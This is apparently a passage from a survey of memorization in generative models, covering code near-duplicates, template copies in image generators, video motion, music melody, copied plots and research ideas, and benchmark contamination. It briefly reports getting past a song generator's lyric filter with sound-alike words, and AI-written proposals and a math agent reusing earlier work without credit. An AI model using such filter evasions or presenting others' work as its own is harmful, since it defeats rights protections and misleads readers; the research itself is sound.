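As with prose, the more often a piece of code occurs in the training data, the more often a model outputs it, according to *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models*. Meeus and colleagues asked whether repeated logic has a similar effect on functional memorization. They searched the midtraining data for two kinds of near-duplicates of each function. Textual near-duplicates share many runs of five tokens with the function. Semantic near-duplicates share few such runs but have an embedding similarity of at least 0.9. The table shows the average number of each kind per Python function for OLMo-3-32B.

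| Output of the target model | Textual near-duplicates | Semantic near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Similar text | 4.8 | 54.7 |
| Similar behaviour, different text | 0.9 | 83.2 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 13.8 |

Functions that the model reproduced in rewritten form had about six times as many semantic near-duplicates as the baseline of 13.8. In all five languages, the number of semantic near-duplicates predicted rewritten matches, while the number of textual near-duplicates predicted textual matches. Three near-duplicates of the commission function used different code with very similar logic. The model may have learned the rates from several such versions, much as the models trained on reworded biographies learned facts they could use without the original wording.

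Developers routinely remove duplicated text from training data, but this leaves rewritten versions in place. Meeus and colleagues therefore recommend removing semantic near-duplicates as well. Their evidence is only a correlation, because they did not train a model on data cleaned this way. The table also groups functions only by the target model's output, so the groups include functions the reference model could write too. Common tasks have many versions and are easy to write, which could explain part of the pattern. Removing the variants might also make a model worse at coding, since it learns from seeing one task solved in several ways.

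The researchers also tried to suppress 275 memorized functions in the finished model. The most successful method trained the model to prefer a function with different behaviour over the memorized one, and the model kept more than 90% of its original score on a mix of coding measures. The researchers warn that the execution test can overstate how well such a fix works, because altering one branch of a function can change many of its outputs while leaving most of the logic intact.

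### Memory or better coding?

The 0.3–3.4% range applies only to functions that Llama 3.1 8B selected, so the rate for all code could be higher or lower. The selection was also imperfect, since several of the published examples look like programming exercises, which the instructions excluded. One decides whether a driver gets a speeding ticket and allows a speed 5 higher on the driver's birthday. Another checks whether a cashier can give change to everyone in a cinema queue, and Llama rated the harm from leaking it 6 out of 10. A model could have learned either from many posted solutions, and neither is a trade secret.

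The reference models had also seen some of the code. StarCoderBase, the reference for StarCoder, had trained on the Python code that StarCoder then trained on again, and one of the two OLMo-3 code collections was in the pretraining data. The third condition excludes any function that the reference model had already memorized, so these rates may be too low.

A more serious problem is that the reference model was worse at programming, which pushes the rates up. Like any earlier checkpoint, it had less training of every kind. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming tasks, the target model solved 51% and the reference model 37%. Some functions may therefore count as memorized only because the reference model made a mistake that the target model had learned to avoid.

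Two of the published examples could be cases of this. One is a Go function that uses a standard technique to limit how many requests a user can make. The target model wrote it correctly, while the reference model got the central step backwards. The other is a Rust function that searches for a password by computing hashes, which are scrambled fingerprints of a text. Both models' code included the key detail of looking for hashes that start with five zeros, but the reference model's version called outdated library functions, returned the wrong kind of result and failed on every input.

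Better coding skill cannot explain the commission rates, because nothing in the name `calculate_commission_rate` suggests Varna, a threshold of 500 or a rate of 4.5%. As with the details in a paraphrase, the evidence is therefore stronger for some functions than for others. The study does not report how many of its matches depend on such arbitrary details.

Meeus and colleagues did not run a matched comparison on functions written after both models finished training, which could have estimated the effect of skill. They suggest that future studies plant artificial functions in the training data. Researchers could assign these functions at random, as Wei and colleagues did with their inserted texts.

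## Template memorization in image generators

An image generator can memorize a template, reproducing most of a training picture and changing one part of it. For example, when users ask for different floor coverings, the model may return the same photograph of a room with a different carpet each time. The fixed part of a template can be a room, a pose or a layout, and the variable part can be a floor, a colour or an object.

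### How a diffusion model generates an image

Most research on this topic examines diffusion models, especially Stable Diffusion, a family of open models that turn text into images. To train such a model, developers take an image with a caption, add random noise to the image, and train a network to predict the noise from the noisy image and the caption. They leave out some of the captions so that the network also learns to work without one. Generating an image reverses the process:

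1. Start from pure random noise. A number called the seed determines the noise.
2. Have the network predict the noise in the current image twice, once with the user's prompt and once without it.
3. Combine the predictions: guided = without + s × (with − without).
4. Remove part of the predicted noise and go back to step 2. After about 50 rounds, a finished image remains.

The guidance strength s, often 7.5, multiplies the prompt's effect on the predicted noise. If the network predicts a noise value of 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, the guided value is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.95.

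Different seeds normally give different images for the same prompt, but a memorized prompt gives nearly the same image from almost any seed. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2025) explains why, assuming the network makes ideal predictions. At the first step, the input is pure noise, so without a prompt the network's best guess at the finished image is close to the average of all training images. With a memorized prompt, its best guess can already be the memorized training image. Guidance multiplies the difference between the two guesses, and the result influences every later step.

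### Flooring pictures that survived deduplication

Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, first described template memorization and called the copies "template verbatims". Many came from online shops that show the same furnished room with carpets in many colours. Webster searched several models for three kinds of copy:

| Model | Duplicates removed before training? | Exact copy of the caption's own image | Exact copy of another image | Template copy |
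|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | No | 71 | 37 | 45 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Yes | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| DeepFloyd IF | Yes | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| Midjourney 4 | Unknown | 2 | 5 | 8 |

These counts are not memorization rates, and Webster searched some models less thoroughly than others. Even so, exact copies almost disappeared in Stable Diffusion 2, while the number of template copies fell by about half. Deduplication software compares whole images, so it can keep both the room with a red carpet and the room with a blue one. The model then trains on the same room many times, much as OLMo-3 trained on many versions of the same business logic.

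### What each type of detector misses

The simplest detector averages the squared differences between corresponding pixels. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and a carpet fills 40% of a picture of a room. If a model copies everything else exactly but changes the carpet's brightness from 0.2 to 0.8, the score is 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.144. Two images of random static score about 0.167 on average, so this detector would rate the copy as almost unrelated to the original.

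Webster detected template copies by searching the training data for the closest images, masking the region that varied, and comparing only the rest. The method requires access to the training images, and it missed copies that the model had cropped or scaled slightly differently.

Copy-detection similarity compares embeddings instead of pixels. The usual network, SSCD, gives similar vectors to an image and to versions of it with shifted colours or different cropping. Testers often count a similarity above 0.5 as a copy. SSCD detects a copied carpet in new colours better than pixel distance does, but it still gives the whole image one score, so a large new object can lower the score enough to miss a copied background.

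*Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a detector that needs no training images. It measures how much the model's predictions with and without the prompt differ, averaged over the denoising steps. The difference is larger for memorized prompts because they steer the model towards the same image whatever the random seed.

They tested the detector on 500 memorized prompts and 2,000 that they assumed were not memorized. Using only the first step of generating one image per prompt, which took 0.2 seconds, it caught 76% of the memorized prompts at a false-positive rate of 1%. With 32 images and ten steps, it caught 98.8%. An older method, which generates 32 finished images and checks whether they resemble each other, caught 53% and took 79 seconds.

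These results probably overstate how well the detector would find template copies. All 500 memorized prompts had produced images with an SSCD similarity above 0.7 to a training image, so the test left out less similar copies. Even within this group, template copies tended to give a weaker signal than exact ones. The detector also flags a prompt without identifying which training image was copied.

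### Partial copies and copies from several sources

An image can contain copied parts without being a copy of any one picture. Somepalli, Singla and colleagues found in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2023) that Stable Diffusion pieces together foreground and background objects it has memorized. Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni showed in *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2026) that everyday prompts can produce such images.

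Print-on-demand shops use software to place artwork on standard photographs of T-shirts, phone cases and rugs, so thousands of product pictures share a background or a human model. The researchers collected 108 product phrases, such as "unisex t-shirt", from these shops' websites and added descriptions such as "Galaxy" or "Floral". With these prompts, they generated 11,400 images in Stable Diffusion 1.4, used software to mask the product, and looked for images whose remaining parts matched. Because the masking often failed, they also inspected the images by eye.

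Of the 108 phrases, 43 returned at least one template, and the researchers found 67 templates in all. The prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt" produced the face of a real person. Yarkoni and colleagues show in their slides that "Walter White wall mural", a prompt from a public collection of user requests, produced elements of a shop's photograph of a mural of oranges.

Whole-image similarity scores miss many of these copies because the new artwork dominates the comparison. They also miss blends, such as an output in which a person had a tattoo from one photograph and hair from another. In an idealized embedding where each quarter of a picture counts equally, an image made from quarters of four unrelated photographs would have a similarity of only 0.25 to each, even though every part was copied.

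Newer detectors have not solved the problem. Yarkoni and colleagues tested a 2025 detector designed for partial memorization, and only 52% of the images it flagged were template copies. *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (Chen, Vice and colleagues, 2026) combines features of small patches, overall content and texture into one score. Its test set had 1,200 image pairs but only about 25 exact or near-exact copies, and most of the other copies shared a style rather than a layout.

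Yarkoni and colleagues asked 70 volunteers to pick out the images with copied elements, and the volunteers largely agreed with the researchers' own judgments. This confirms that the likeness is visible, but likeness alone does not prove memorization. Product photographs are often alike, and the researchers did not measure how closely the outputs resembled photographs the model had never seen. A specific tattoo or an identifiable face is much stronger evidence than a phone case on a plain background.

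They also found templates in newer models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Midjourney 6.1, though fewer than in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

### The relabelling test

Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, supply the missing controls. The "null" in their title is the range of scores to expect without memorization. Their test for a whole model works as follows:

1. Collect a sample of the model's outputs, a set of its training images, and an equally large set of comparable images that it did not train on.
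2. Count the outputs that are near-copies of a training image, and subtract the number that are near-copies of an unseen one.
3. Mix the two sets of real images, relabel a random half as "training", and compute the difference again. Repeat this 199 times.
4. Compute p = (1 + the number of relabellings that score at least as high as the true labels) / 200.

If no relabelling reaches the true score, p is 1/200, or 0.005. A model that has not memorized anything may still produce images typical of its training data. But those images should not be systematically closer to the ones it trained on than to others from the same source, so swapping the labels should make no systematic difference.

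Majhi and Bagchi trained 29 small generators on sets of tiny photographs. Four reproduced training images in at least a fifth of their outputs, 24 reproduced essentially none, and the researchers set aside one borderline case. All the methods below detected the four that copied.

| Method | Flagged among the 24 that copied essentially nothing |
|---|---|
| Older data-copying test, with its standard threshold | 10 |
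| Relabelling test, share of outputs whose nearest real image is a training image | 7 |
| Relabelling test, count of near-copies | 0 |

The older test assumes that if a model does not copy, its outputs will be as far from the training images as unseen images are. A model that produces only very typical images breaks this assumption. In a simulation, the older test gave strong evidence of copying for such a model, even though the model had no access to the training data. The relabelling test gave p = 0.91, which is no evidence of copying.

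The seven flags in the middle row come from models whose outputs were slightly closer to training images than to unseen ones but did not copy any training images. The relabelling test correctly flagged these models as dependent on their training images, so finding copies also requires a score that counts only near-copies.

### Control images for Stable Diffusion

A single image has no labels to swap, so Majhi and Bagchi used a matched comparison. They took 61 images from MemBench, a benchmark of prompts that make Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduce training images, and scored each image by the median SSCD similarity between it and the outputs from its prompts.

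A naive test checks whether the outputs generated from an image's caption resemble that image more than they resemble random images. When Majhi and Bagchi tried this on 2,365 control images that the model had not memorized, the test wrongly flagged 596 of them, about one in four. These errors occur because a caption describes its image. An output for "brown dog on a beach" will resemble a photograph of a brown dog on a beach more than it resembles a random photograph, whether or not the model memorized that photograph.

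A valid baseline compares each control image with outputs from its own caption, and the number of captions also matters. The first version of the baseline drew single outputs at random from a pool covering many captions. This made the spread of the control scores about three times too narrow, because some images consistently resemble their outputs more than others do and pooling averaged out those differences. With this baseline, the test flagged 47 images as memorized.

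For the final baseline, they generated 12 images for each of 300 control captions. They ranked each benchmark image against the controls and calculated its p-value with the same formula as Cooper and colleagues. Because they tested 61 images at once, they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which keeps the expected share of false claims at or below 5%. The procedure sorts the p-values from lowest to highest, finds the last rank k at which p ≤ 0.05 × k/61, and accepts every image up to that rank.

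Here k was 36, so the limit was 0.05 × 36/61 = 0.0295. An image passes if at most seven controls score as high as it does, because seven give a p-value of 8/301, or 0.0266, while eight give 0.0299. The procedure certified 36 of the 61 images. When the researchers treated 61 of the controls as candidates, it made a false discovery in 0.01% of 20,000 random splits.

Only 39 of the 1,826 outputs from the benchmark's prompts were pixel-level copies, and they reproduced just five images. Most of the memorization was in the layout, which pixel distance misses.

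The model may still have memorized some of the 25 images that failed. A median detects images that the model usually reproduces, so it can miss one that appears in only a few of a hundred outputs. When the researchers scored each image by its highest similarity instead and treated the controls the same way, they certified about 46 images.

The choice of score also affects how well a countermeasure seems to work. One method adjusts the prompt's embedding before generation to weaken the model's response. At one setting, it reduced the number of certified images, a measure of typical copying, from 36 to zero, but 21 images still had at least one output above the benchmark's similarity cut-off of 0.5.

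### Stable Diffusion 2 and a family of 65 photographs

The same audit failed on Stable Diffusion 2 because it looked for copies of individual images. Majhi and Bagchi started with memorized prompts that Webster had found, mostly captions of flooring photographs. They searched the training data and found 164 different source images for 197 prompts, some of which shared a source. They generated eight outputs per prompt, or 1,576 in total.

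The audit certified none of the 164 images. The typical similarity between a source image and its own outputs was 0.030, lower than the 0.058 for the controls. Yet 1,184 of the 1,576 outputs (75%) had a similarity above 0.5 to at least one of the 164 images. Only 40 (2.5%) were that similar to the image matched to their caption.

The model had learned groups of related pictures. Sorting the 164 images by similarity produced 56 families, the largest of which contained 65 photographs of one room with different floors. When prompted with the caption for one floor, the model reproduced the room, but usually not the picture paired with that caption. Checking each photograph separately would therefore miss that the model had memorized the room.

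Majhi and Bagchi then compared each output from the prompts and the control captions with all 164 images and used its highest similarity. This flagged 189 of the 197 prompts. The median score was 0.72 for the memorized prompts and 0.09 for the controls, and no control scored above 0.16.

The controls were captions of all kinds, while the candidates were mostly flooring captions. A caption for an unseen floor might also produce a room that resembles one of the 164, so the 5% error rate is not guaranteed. The gap between 0.72 and 0.16 is probably too large to be explained by this difference, but testing captions of flooring photographs that the model never saw would settle the question. Testing whole families against controls gave a lower count, with 27 of the 56 passing.

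### Motion in video

A video generator can copy how something moves while changing how it looks. The strongest study of this, *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024), measures content and motion separately. For content, it compares every frame of the output with every frame of a training video and keeps the highest SSCD similarity.

The test for memorized motion computes optical flow, which gives each pixel an arrow showing how it moves from one frame to the next. It compares the directions of the arrows in two videos, scoring identical directions 1 and opposite directions −1. It averages these scores over the whole picture and over three consecutive pairs of frames, then takes the score of the best-matching stretch. A score above 0.5 counts as memorized motion.

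Any two videos in which the camera pans left would otherwise match, so the researchers filter out stretches where nearly all pixels move in the same direction or hardly move. The filter raised the detector's F1 score, measured against human labels, from 0.63 to 0.87 out of 1. F1 accounts for both missed copies and false alarms.

They then prompted four models with the captions of heavily duplicated training videos:

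| Model | Memorized content | Memorized motion |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | 18.02% | 33.10% |
| LaVie | 20.21% | 25.25% |
| VideoCrafter1 | 3.81% | 19.25% |
| VideoCrafter2 | 3.93% | 22.68% |

A test that compared only frames would therefore miss much of the copying, especially in the two VideoCrafter models. The rates are high partly because the researchers chose prompts that were likely to trigger memorization. They did not measure how often the outputs matched the motion of unseen videos, so some matches may be ordinary movements, such as a flag waving.

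Researchers also disagree about optical flow itself. *VidLeaks* (2026) argues that it is unreliable because video models learn random motion textures rather than exact paths. Its test generates several videos from the same prompt and checks whether the scenes develop in the same way. They did so more consistently for training videos than for unseen ones.

Zhang and Ping (2026), in *Did You Steal My Shot?*, built a detector for copied camera movements, such as the dolly zoom, in which the camera moves while the lens zooms. When a camera rolls, pixels at the edge of the picture move faster than pixels near the centre, so the detector also measures local rotation, which stays the same across the picture. It finds similar movements whatever the scene shows, but many films use a dolly zoom, so a match does not show which film a model learned it from, or whether it memorized any film.

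### Melody in music

A cover song keeps the melody but changes the singer, instruments and recording. *MelodySim* (2025) cites an analysis of 17 plagiarism lawsuits in which melody was the most important factor.

The most careful audit is by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*. They tested MixAudio, a generator that produces separate instrument parts from recordings that the user supplies. For each of 994 generated parts, they searched the training data for matches with musicDNA, a model built to recognize a work across different performances. Listeners then judged the 59 parts that musicDNA flagged:

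- One substantially reproduced a training work whose rights holders were missing from the record of inputs.
- In 28 cases, the output reproduced a training part, but the record already named its rights holders.
- The other 30 were unrelated to the training part or shared only commonplace material with it.

A general-purpose audio embedding did much worse. It flagged 56 parts, and listeners judged 55 of them unrelated to the training music. General embeddings had the same weakness with code.

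The low count comes from a company testing its own generator with its own detector. Listeners judged only flagged parts, so the audit cannot measure how many copies were missed by all the detectors. MixAudio also generates no vocals, so the result is little evidence about sung melodies.

*YuE* (2025) tested its full-song generator under conditions that favour memorization, giving it 30 seconds of audio and the original lyrics. It compared 1,200 outputs with training songs, using a model sensitive to melody. The similarities were well below those between known cover versions, and moderate even compared with those between songs of the same genre. This is a useful baseline, and *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) reports that few developers publish any memorization test.

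However, *Ghost in the Encoder* (2026) cites work by Roh and colleagues in which a song's exact lyrics made YuE reproduce the song. Both findings can be true, because 1,200 training songs might not include the few that the model memorized best. Roh and colleagues also got past the lyric filter of Suno, a commercial song generator, by replacing the lyrics with different words that sounded alike, and the similar sound was enough to make Suno reproduce the song.

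## Copied plots, characters and research ideas

A story can have the same events and characters as a novel without sharing a sentence with it, and a research proposal can repeat an earlier paper's method under new names. Comparing the wording would miss both, so a tester has to compare plots or arguments. Because these are much more general than the text, unrelated works are more likely to match.

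### Events and characters from novels

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *CopyBench*, tested models for copied events and characters as well as copied text. For text, they gave a model 200 words from one of 16 novels and checked whether it continued with nearly the same 50 words as the book. For events and characters, they used 118 copyrighted novels that have CliffsNotes study guides:

1. Have GPT-4 extract about twenty key events and the characters' names from the study guide's plot summary.
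2. Give the model under test one of the first five events as an opening and ask it to write an original story.
3. Have a smaller model, Flan-T5-XL, judge whether each event occurs in the story.
4. Count the characters whose names appear in the story but not in the prompt.
5. Count the story as copying events if it contains more than five of them, and as copying characters if it contains more than three.

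The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are now historical.

| Model | Near-exact text | Events | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.4% | 4.0% | 10.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.4% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

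In both Llama families, all three kinds of copying in the table increased with model size. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, near-exact copying fell while event and character copying rose, so a test of wording alone would have shown only the decrease. The table can't show whether models copy plots more often than words, because its columns use different thresholds and the text column uses different books.

The MemFree filter, which blocks runs of words from the protected text, also failed to reduce the copying of events and characters. It cut Llama 3 70B's near-exact copying from 10.5% to 0.6%, but event copying rose from 6.9% to 7.2% and character copying stayed at about 15.5%. Instruction tuning, which turns a model into an assistant, helped more in some cases. The tuned version of Llama 3 70B scored lower on all three measures, while the tuned version of Mixtral copied less text but more events.

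The event count is fairly noisy. When annotators checked 82 of the stories, they disagreed with about a third of the events that Flan-T5-XL found. They accepted 93% of the character matches, which depend only on names.

The prompts also reveal part of the plot. In one opening, Atticus Finch is appointed to defend Tom Robinson, a black man accused of raping a white woman. The resulting story includes a trial, as any writer's probably would. Tom also dies while trying to escape from prison, as he does in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, which is much harder to guess. The output also contains the phrase "the beginning of the novel", so the model was summarizing the book instead of inventing a story. Another opening names only Scout Finch and the town of Maycomb, and the output adds Atticus, Jem, Dill and Tom Robinson.

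Names like these are strong evidence of memorization, but a model could have learned them from study guides, reviews or pages about the film. The benchmark also lacks a matched comparison set of novels published after training ended, with summaries prepared in the same way.

Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, compare a wider range of features. Their framework, PSALM, uses a language model to score two texts for similarity in writing style, narrative voice, character, plot, scenes and invented world. Specific shared details, such as a map or system of magic, count for more than general similarities, such as a sense that the world is coherent. A separate score estimates how much of the resemblance consists of stock material, such as a reluctant hero.

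They fine-tuned a small Llama model on about 500 translated passages from pre-1900 Dutch literature. Similarity to the source works rose on every dimension and persisted after they trained the model to unlearn some of the works. However, the model's stories already showed some similarity before fine-tuning. The original model also got abstract scenarios as prompts, while the fine-tuned model got the questions it had trained on, which mention characters, settings or events from the source. Some of the increase may therefore come from the prompts, and giving both models the same ones would have shown how much.

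### Research proposals with borrowed methods

Experts who judge whether a research idea is new do not usually suspect plagiarism. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) told 13 experts to assume plagiarism and look for the sources of 50 AI-written research documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 36 of the documents, which were new proposals on the experts' own topics. The other 14 were examples that other researchers had published to demonstrate their systems.

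The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (the method matches one or two earlier papers step by step). A score of 4 meant that a significant part of the method mixed two or three earlier papers. Eighteen documents (36%) scored 4 or 5. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the source papers' authors, who confirmed 12 of these cases (24% of all documents).

One of the published examples proposed measuring a language model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph". The expert matched each part of the method to a 2023 paper, which calls the same object a weighted adjacency matrix. Its authors agreed with the match. Reviewers in the earlier study had rated the proposal without noticing the overlap.

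To test automated detectors, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise the methods of 480 papers as new proposals. The table shows how many of the disguised proposals two language models caught.

| What the detector had | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source paper | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and a search engine for papers | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The proposal only | 1.3% | 32.7% |

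GPT-4o may have done better without help because it had written the disguised versions. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, and OpenScholar, an academic search system, caught none of the 36 proposals the researchers tested them on. Recognizing a copied method was much easier than finding the paper it came from.

Search has improved since then. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which language models merged two to four real papers into one article and teams searched 100,000 papers for the sources. The best system searched separately for each sentence, using both shared words and embeddings. Its top ten results contained 85.4% of the sources on average, and its top 100 contained 96.3%. The organizers chose articles with recoverable traces of their sources, which makes the task easier than real detection.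 A search system also returns its ten closest papers for an article that copied nothing, so someone still has to decide whether any of them is a source.

The 24% figure is good evidence that AI-written proposals often reuse earlier methods without credit. It is weaker evidence of whether they do so more often than human-written ones, because all 50 documents were AI-written. The instruction to presume plagiarism may also have raised the scores, and in four cases the supposed source's authors lowered the score by two points or more.

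Another problem with using the figure to measure memorization is that the system that wrote the 36 new proposals first retrieved related papers from Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, and used them to generate ideas. Claude may have reworded a paper that was in its prompt, which would be plagiarism but not evidence of memorization.

### The Erdős problems

Copied ideas are easier to test for in mathematics, where a solution is right or wrong and the literature usually has dates. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran a research agent called Aletheia on 700 problems listed as open in a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The agent produced 212 answers that its own checker marked as potentially correct, and human graders reached a clear verdict on 200 of them. They found that 137 were wrong, 50 were correct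 only for an unintended reading of the problem, and 13 correctly solved the intended problem.

The latest version of the paper, from February 2026, lists four of the 13 as seemingly new and nine as already solved. For five of the nine, Aletheia found the published solution in the literature. For the other four, it worked out an answer that people later found there. The count of new solutions fell from nine as experts found earlier work. Searching the literature took them longer than checking the mathematics.

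Feng and colleagues warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which an AI system reproduces knowledge from its training data without acknowledging the source. Proof-checking software cannot detect this, because a copied proof can still be correct.

The researchers' example is Erdős problem 1089, which asks how many points in a space of many dimensions guarantee a given number of different distances. Two mathematicians had answered it in a remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without realizing that Erdős had asked it. There is no record in Aletheia's logs of it opening that paper, but the 1983 sequel appears in them many times, and the proof cites the sequel for one of its two halves. The researchers call this a very likely case of subconscious plagiarism. They may well be right, but the other half of the proof is short, and Aletheia might have worked it out using the sequel's result.

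Aletheia's construction for Problem 935, by contrast, matches an earlier one that it did not copy. The mathematician Wouter van Doorn had posted the same construction on the page of a related problem on 20 November 2025, but the model's training data ended before that date and, according to the logs, the agent did not open the page. Feng and colleagues add that experts know this kind of argument well, so Aletheia and van Doorn may both have drawn on the same older mathematics.

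In problem 397, even an exact match is hard to interpret. Let C(m) be the number of ways to choose m objects from 2m, so that C(2) = 6 and C(3) = 20. The problem asks whether products of such numbers can be equal in infinitely many ways. Aletheia showed that they can, because for every k of at least 3,

C(k) × C(2k − 2) × C(8k² − 8k + 2) = C(k − 1) × C(2k) × C(8k² − 8k + 1)

For k = 3, this is 20 × 70 × C(50) = 6 × 924 × C(49), which holds because C(50) is 3.96 times C(49). Another team later found the same solution with different AI systems. People then noticed that the problem was essentially a question from a 2012 selection test for China's mathematical olympiad team.

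The rest of the equation determines the expression 8k² − 8k + 2. In general, C(x) / C(x − 1) = 4 − 2/x. The four smaller terms balance only if this ratio equals 4 − 1/(2k − 1)², so x has to be 2(2k − 1)², which is 8k² − 8k + 2. Anyone who starts with the same four terms will get the same formula without copying it. The story of *To Kill a Mockingbird* doesn't require the name Atticus Finch, so a matching name is better evidence of memorization than a matching formula.

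### What a model would write anyway

A stock plot is the story equivalent of a forced answer. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the start of a Franz Kafka short story in which a lost man asks a policeman the way. In Kafka's ending, the policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. None of GPT-4's 100 continuations resembled this. In 50 of them, the policeman tells the man to take the second left, and 16 mention a bakery. If a writer had published a story with those directions, many of the continuations would look like copies of it.

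Xu and colleagues turned this into a measure of how predictable a plot element is. They cut a story off at several points before the element, had a model write many continuations from each point, and used GPT-4 to judge what share contained something similar. If p_j is the share for continuations that start after segment j, the score is

score = − Σ λʲ log p_j / Σ λʲ

where λ is a constant below 1, so continuations with less of the story to go on count for more. An element that appears in half of all continuations scores 0.69, and one that appears in 1% scores 4.6.

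A tester could use the score to discount stock elements, but the continuations should come from a model that has not trained on the story. If GPT-4 had memorized Kafka's ending, the ending would turn up in most continuations and get a low score, just like a cliché.

A model's story may closely resemble a particular story without being copied from it. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared stories that people and ten models wrote in response to the same prompts from a Reddit forum. For each human story, an automated test judged whether another person's story or a model's story was closer in plot. The other person's story was closer only 30.8% of the time. The researchers attribute this to models producing a kind of average story, which is closer to most human stories than those stories are to each other. Some of the Reddit stories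 may also have been in the models' training data. Either way, a tester who finds that a model's story resembles a particular novel should check how closely it resembles other novels on the same subject.

*Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the best estimate of how often models independently come up with the same research ideas as people. Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated 3,000 ideas from the abstracts of 30 recent papers, and 407 of them (13.6%) included a contribution that was missing from the earlier papers checked but appeared in a later one. The later papers came out after the model's training data ended, so it cannot have memorized them.

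This rate depends on a generous definition of a match. One shared contribution was enough, and another language model did the matching. The later papers also cite the same starting papers, which probably led people and the model to the same next steps. Some of the human researchers may have used similar models to find their ideas.

Liu and colleagues also measured how well detectors tell copies from new ideas. They reworded 95 recent papers in four ways each to make 380 disguised copies. They ran each detector twice, once with the source paper among up to 20 candidates and once with it removed. A detector that responds to the copying should stop flagging a proposal when its source is removed. The table includes filters from AI Scientist and CoI-Agent, two systems that generate research ideas, and the researchers' own detector, ClaimNov, which compares a proposal with earlier work claim by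 claim.

| Detector | Flagged with the source present (of 380) | Flagged with the source removed (of 380) | Wrongly flagged among 400 of the ideas that later papers matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter from the system that Gupta and Pruthi used | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| AI Scientist | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

The filter in the top row caught every copy because it flagged almost everything. When Gupta and Pruthi ran it with an older model and a search engine, it discarded only about 1% of proposals, so the same method can flag far too much or far too little. ClaimNov did far better, but its test always included the source among a handful of candidates, so it didn't have to search for the source, which is where earlier detectors failed.

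### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Each rival explanation for a resemblance suggests a different test:

| Rival explanation | Test |
|---|---|
| Stock plot or obvious next step | Count how often a model that has not trained on the work produces the same element |
| Independent rediscovery | Search for matches in equally large sets of works from before and after the end of training |
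| Retrieval from the web | Run the system again without search, and check its logs for the pages it opened |
| Another source, such as a summary | Search the training data for other accounts of the same plot or method |

The rate of matches with later works gives an estimate of how often independent work coincides. If Gupta and Pruthi's experts had searched later papers with the same suspicion, the difference between the match rates for earlier and later papers would have been better evidence of copying than the 24% alone. The comparison would still be imperfect, because later papers build on earlier ones and fields change direction.

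Logs can show that an agent did not open a paper, as with problem 1089, but not whether the paper was in the training data.

In the cleanest experiment, testers would add a random selection of invented plots to a model's training data, as *Hubble* did with biographies. They would then prompt the model with the opening of every plot and compare how many later events it reproduced from the included plots and from the omitted ones. People should write the plots and include turns that the opening does not suggest, because the models in *FictionalQA* may have guessed events that another language model had invented.

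## Reworded test questions and benchmark contamination

People compare AI models mainly by their scores on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers. Many benchmarks are public, so their questions can end up in a model's training data, either word for word or in another form. Researchers call this benchmark contamination. The model may then recall an answer it could not have worked out, in which case its score overstates its ability.

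Testers check for contamination by examining the training data, the model's internal signals, and its answers to altered or newly written questions.

### Searching for shared runs of words

Developers usually search their training data for runs of words that also occur in test questions. According to Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, OpenAI counted 13 consecutive shared words as contamination for GPT-3 and 50 shared characters for GPT-4. With 13 words, the search works as follows:

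1. List every run of 13 consecutive words in the test questions and store the runs in an index.
2. Go through the training data and look up each run of 13 words in the index.
3. Flag any training document that contains a match.

Small changes defeat this search, as they did the MemFree filter. In a 40-word question, replacing words 13, 26 and 39 is enough.

Yang and colleagues give an example from GSM8K, a benchmark of about 8,800 school arithmetic problems. In the original, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and she eats some, bakes with some and sells the rest. In the reworded version, the ducks "produce" the eggs and Janet "consumes" three of them. The numbers and the answer are the same, but the two versions share at most four words in a row.

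A translation shares little with the original except names and numbers. A question with changed numbers is harder to classify. One GSM8K test question is about Emil, who will be half his father's age and twice his brother's when he turns 24. A training question describes the same age relationships among Diane, Alex and Allison, with different numbers. The answers differ (50 and 47), but the method is the same. Yang and colleagues leave open whether such a pair counts as contamination.

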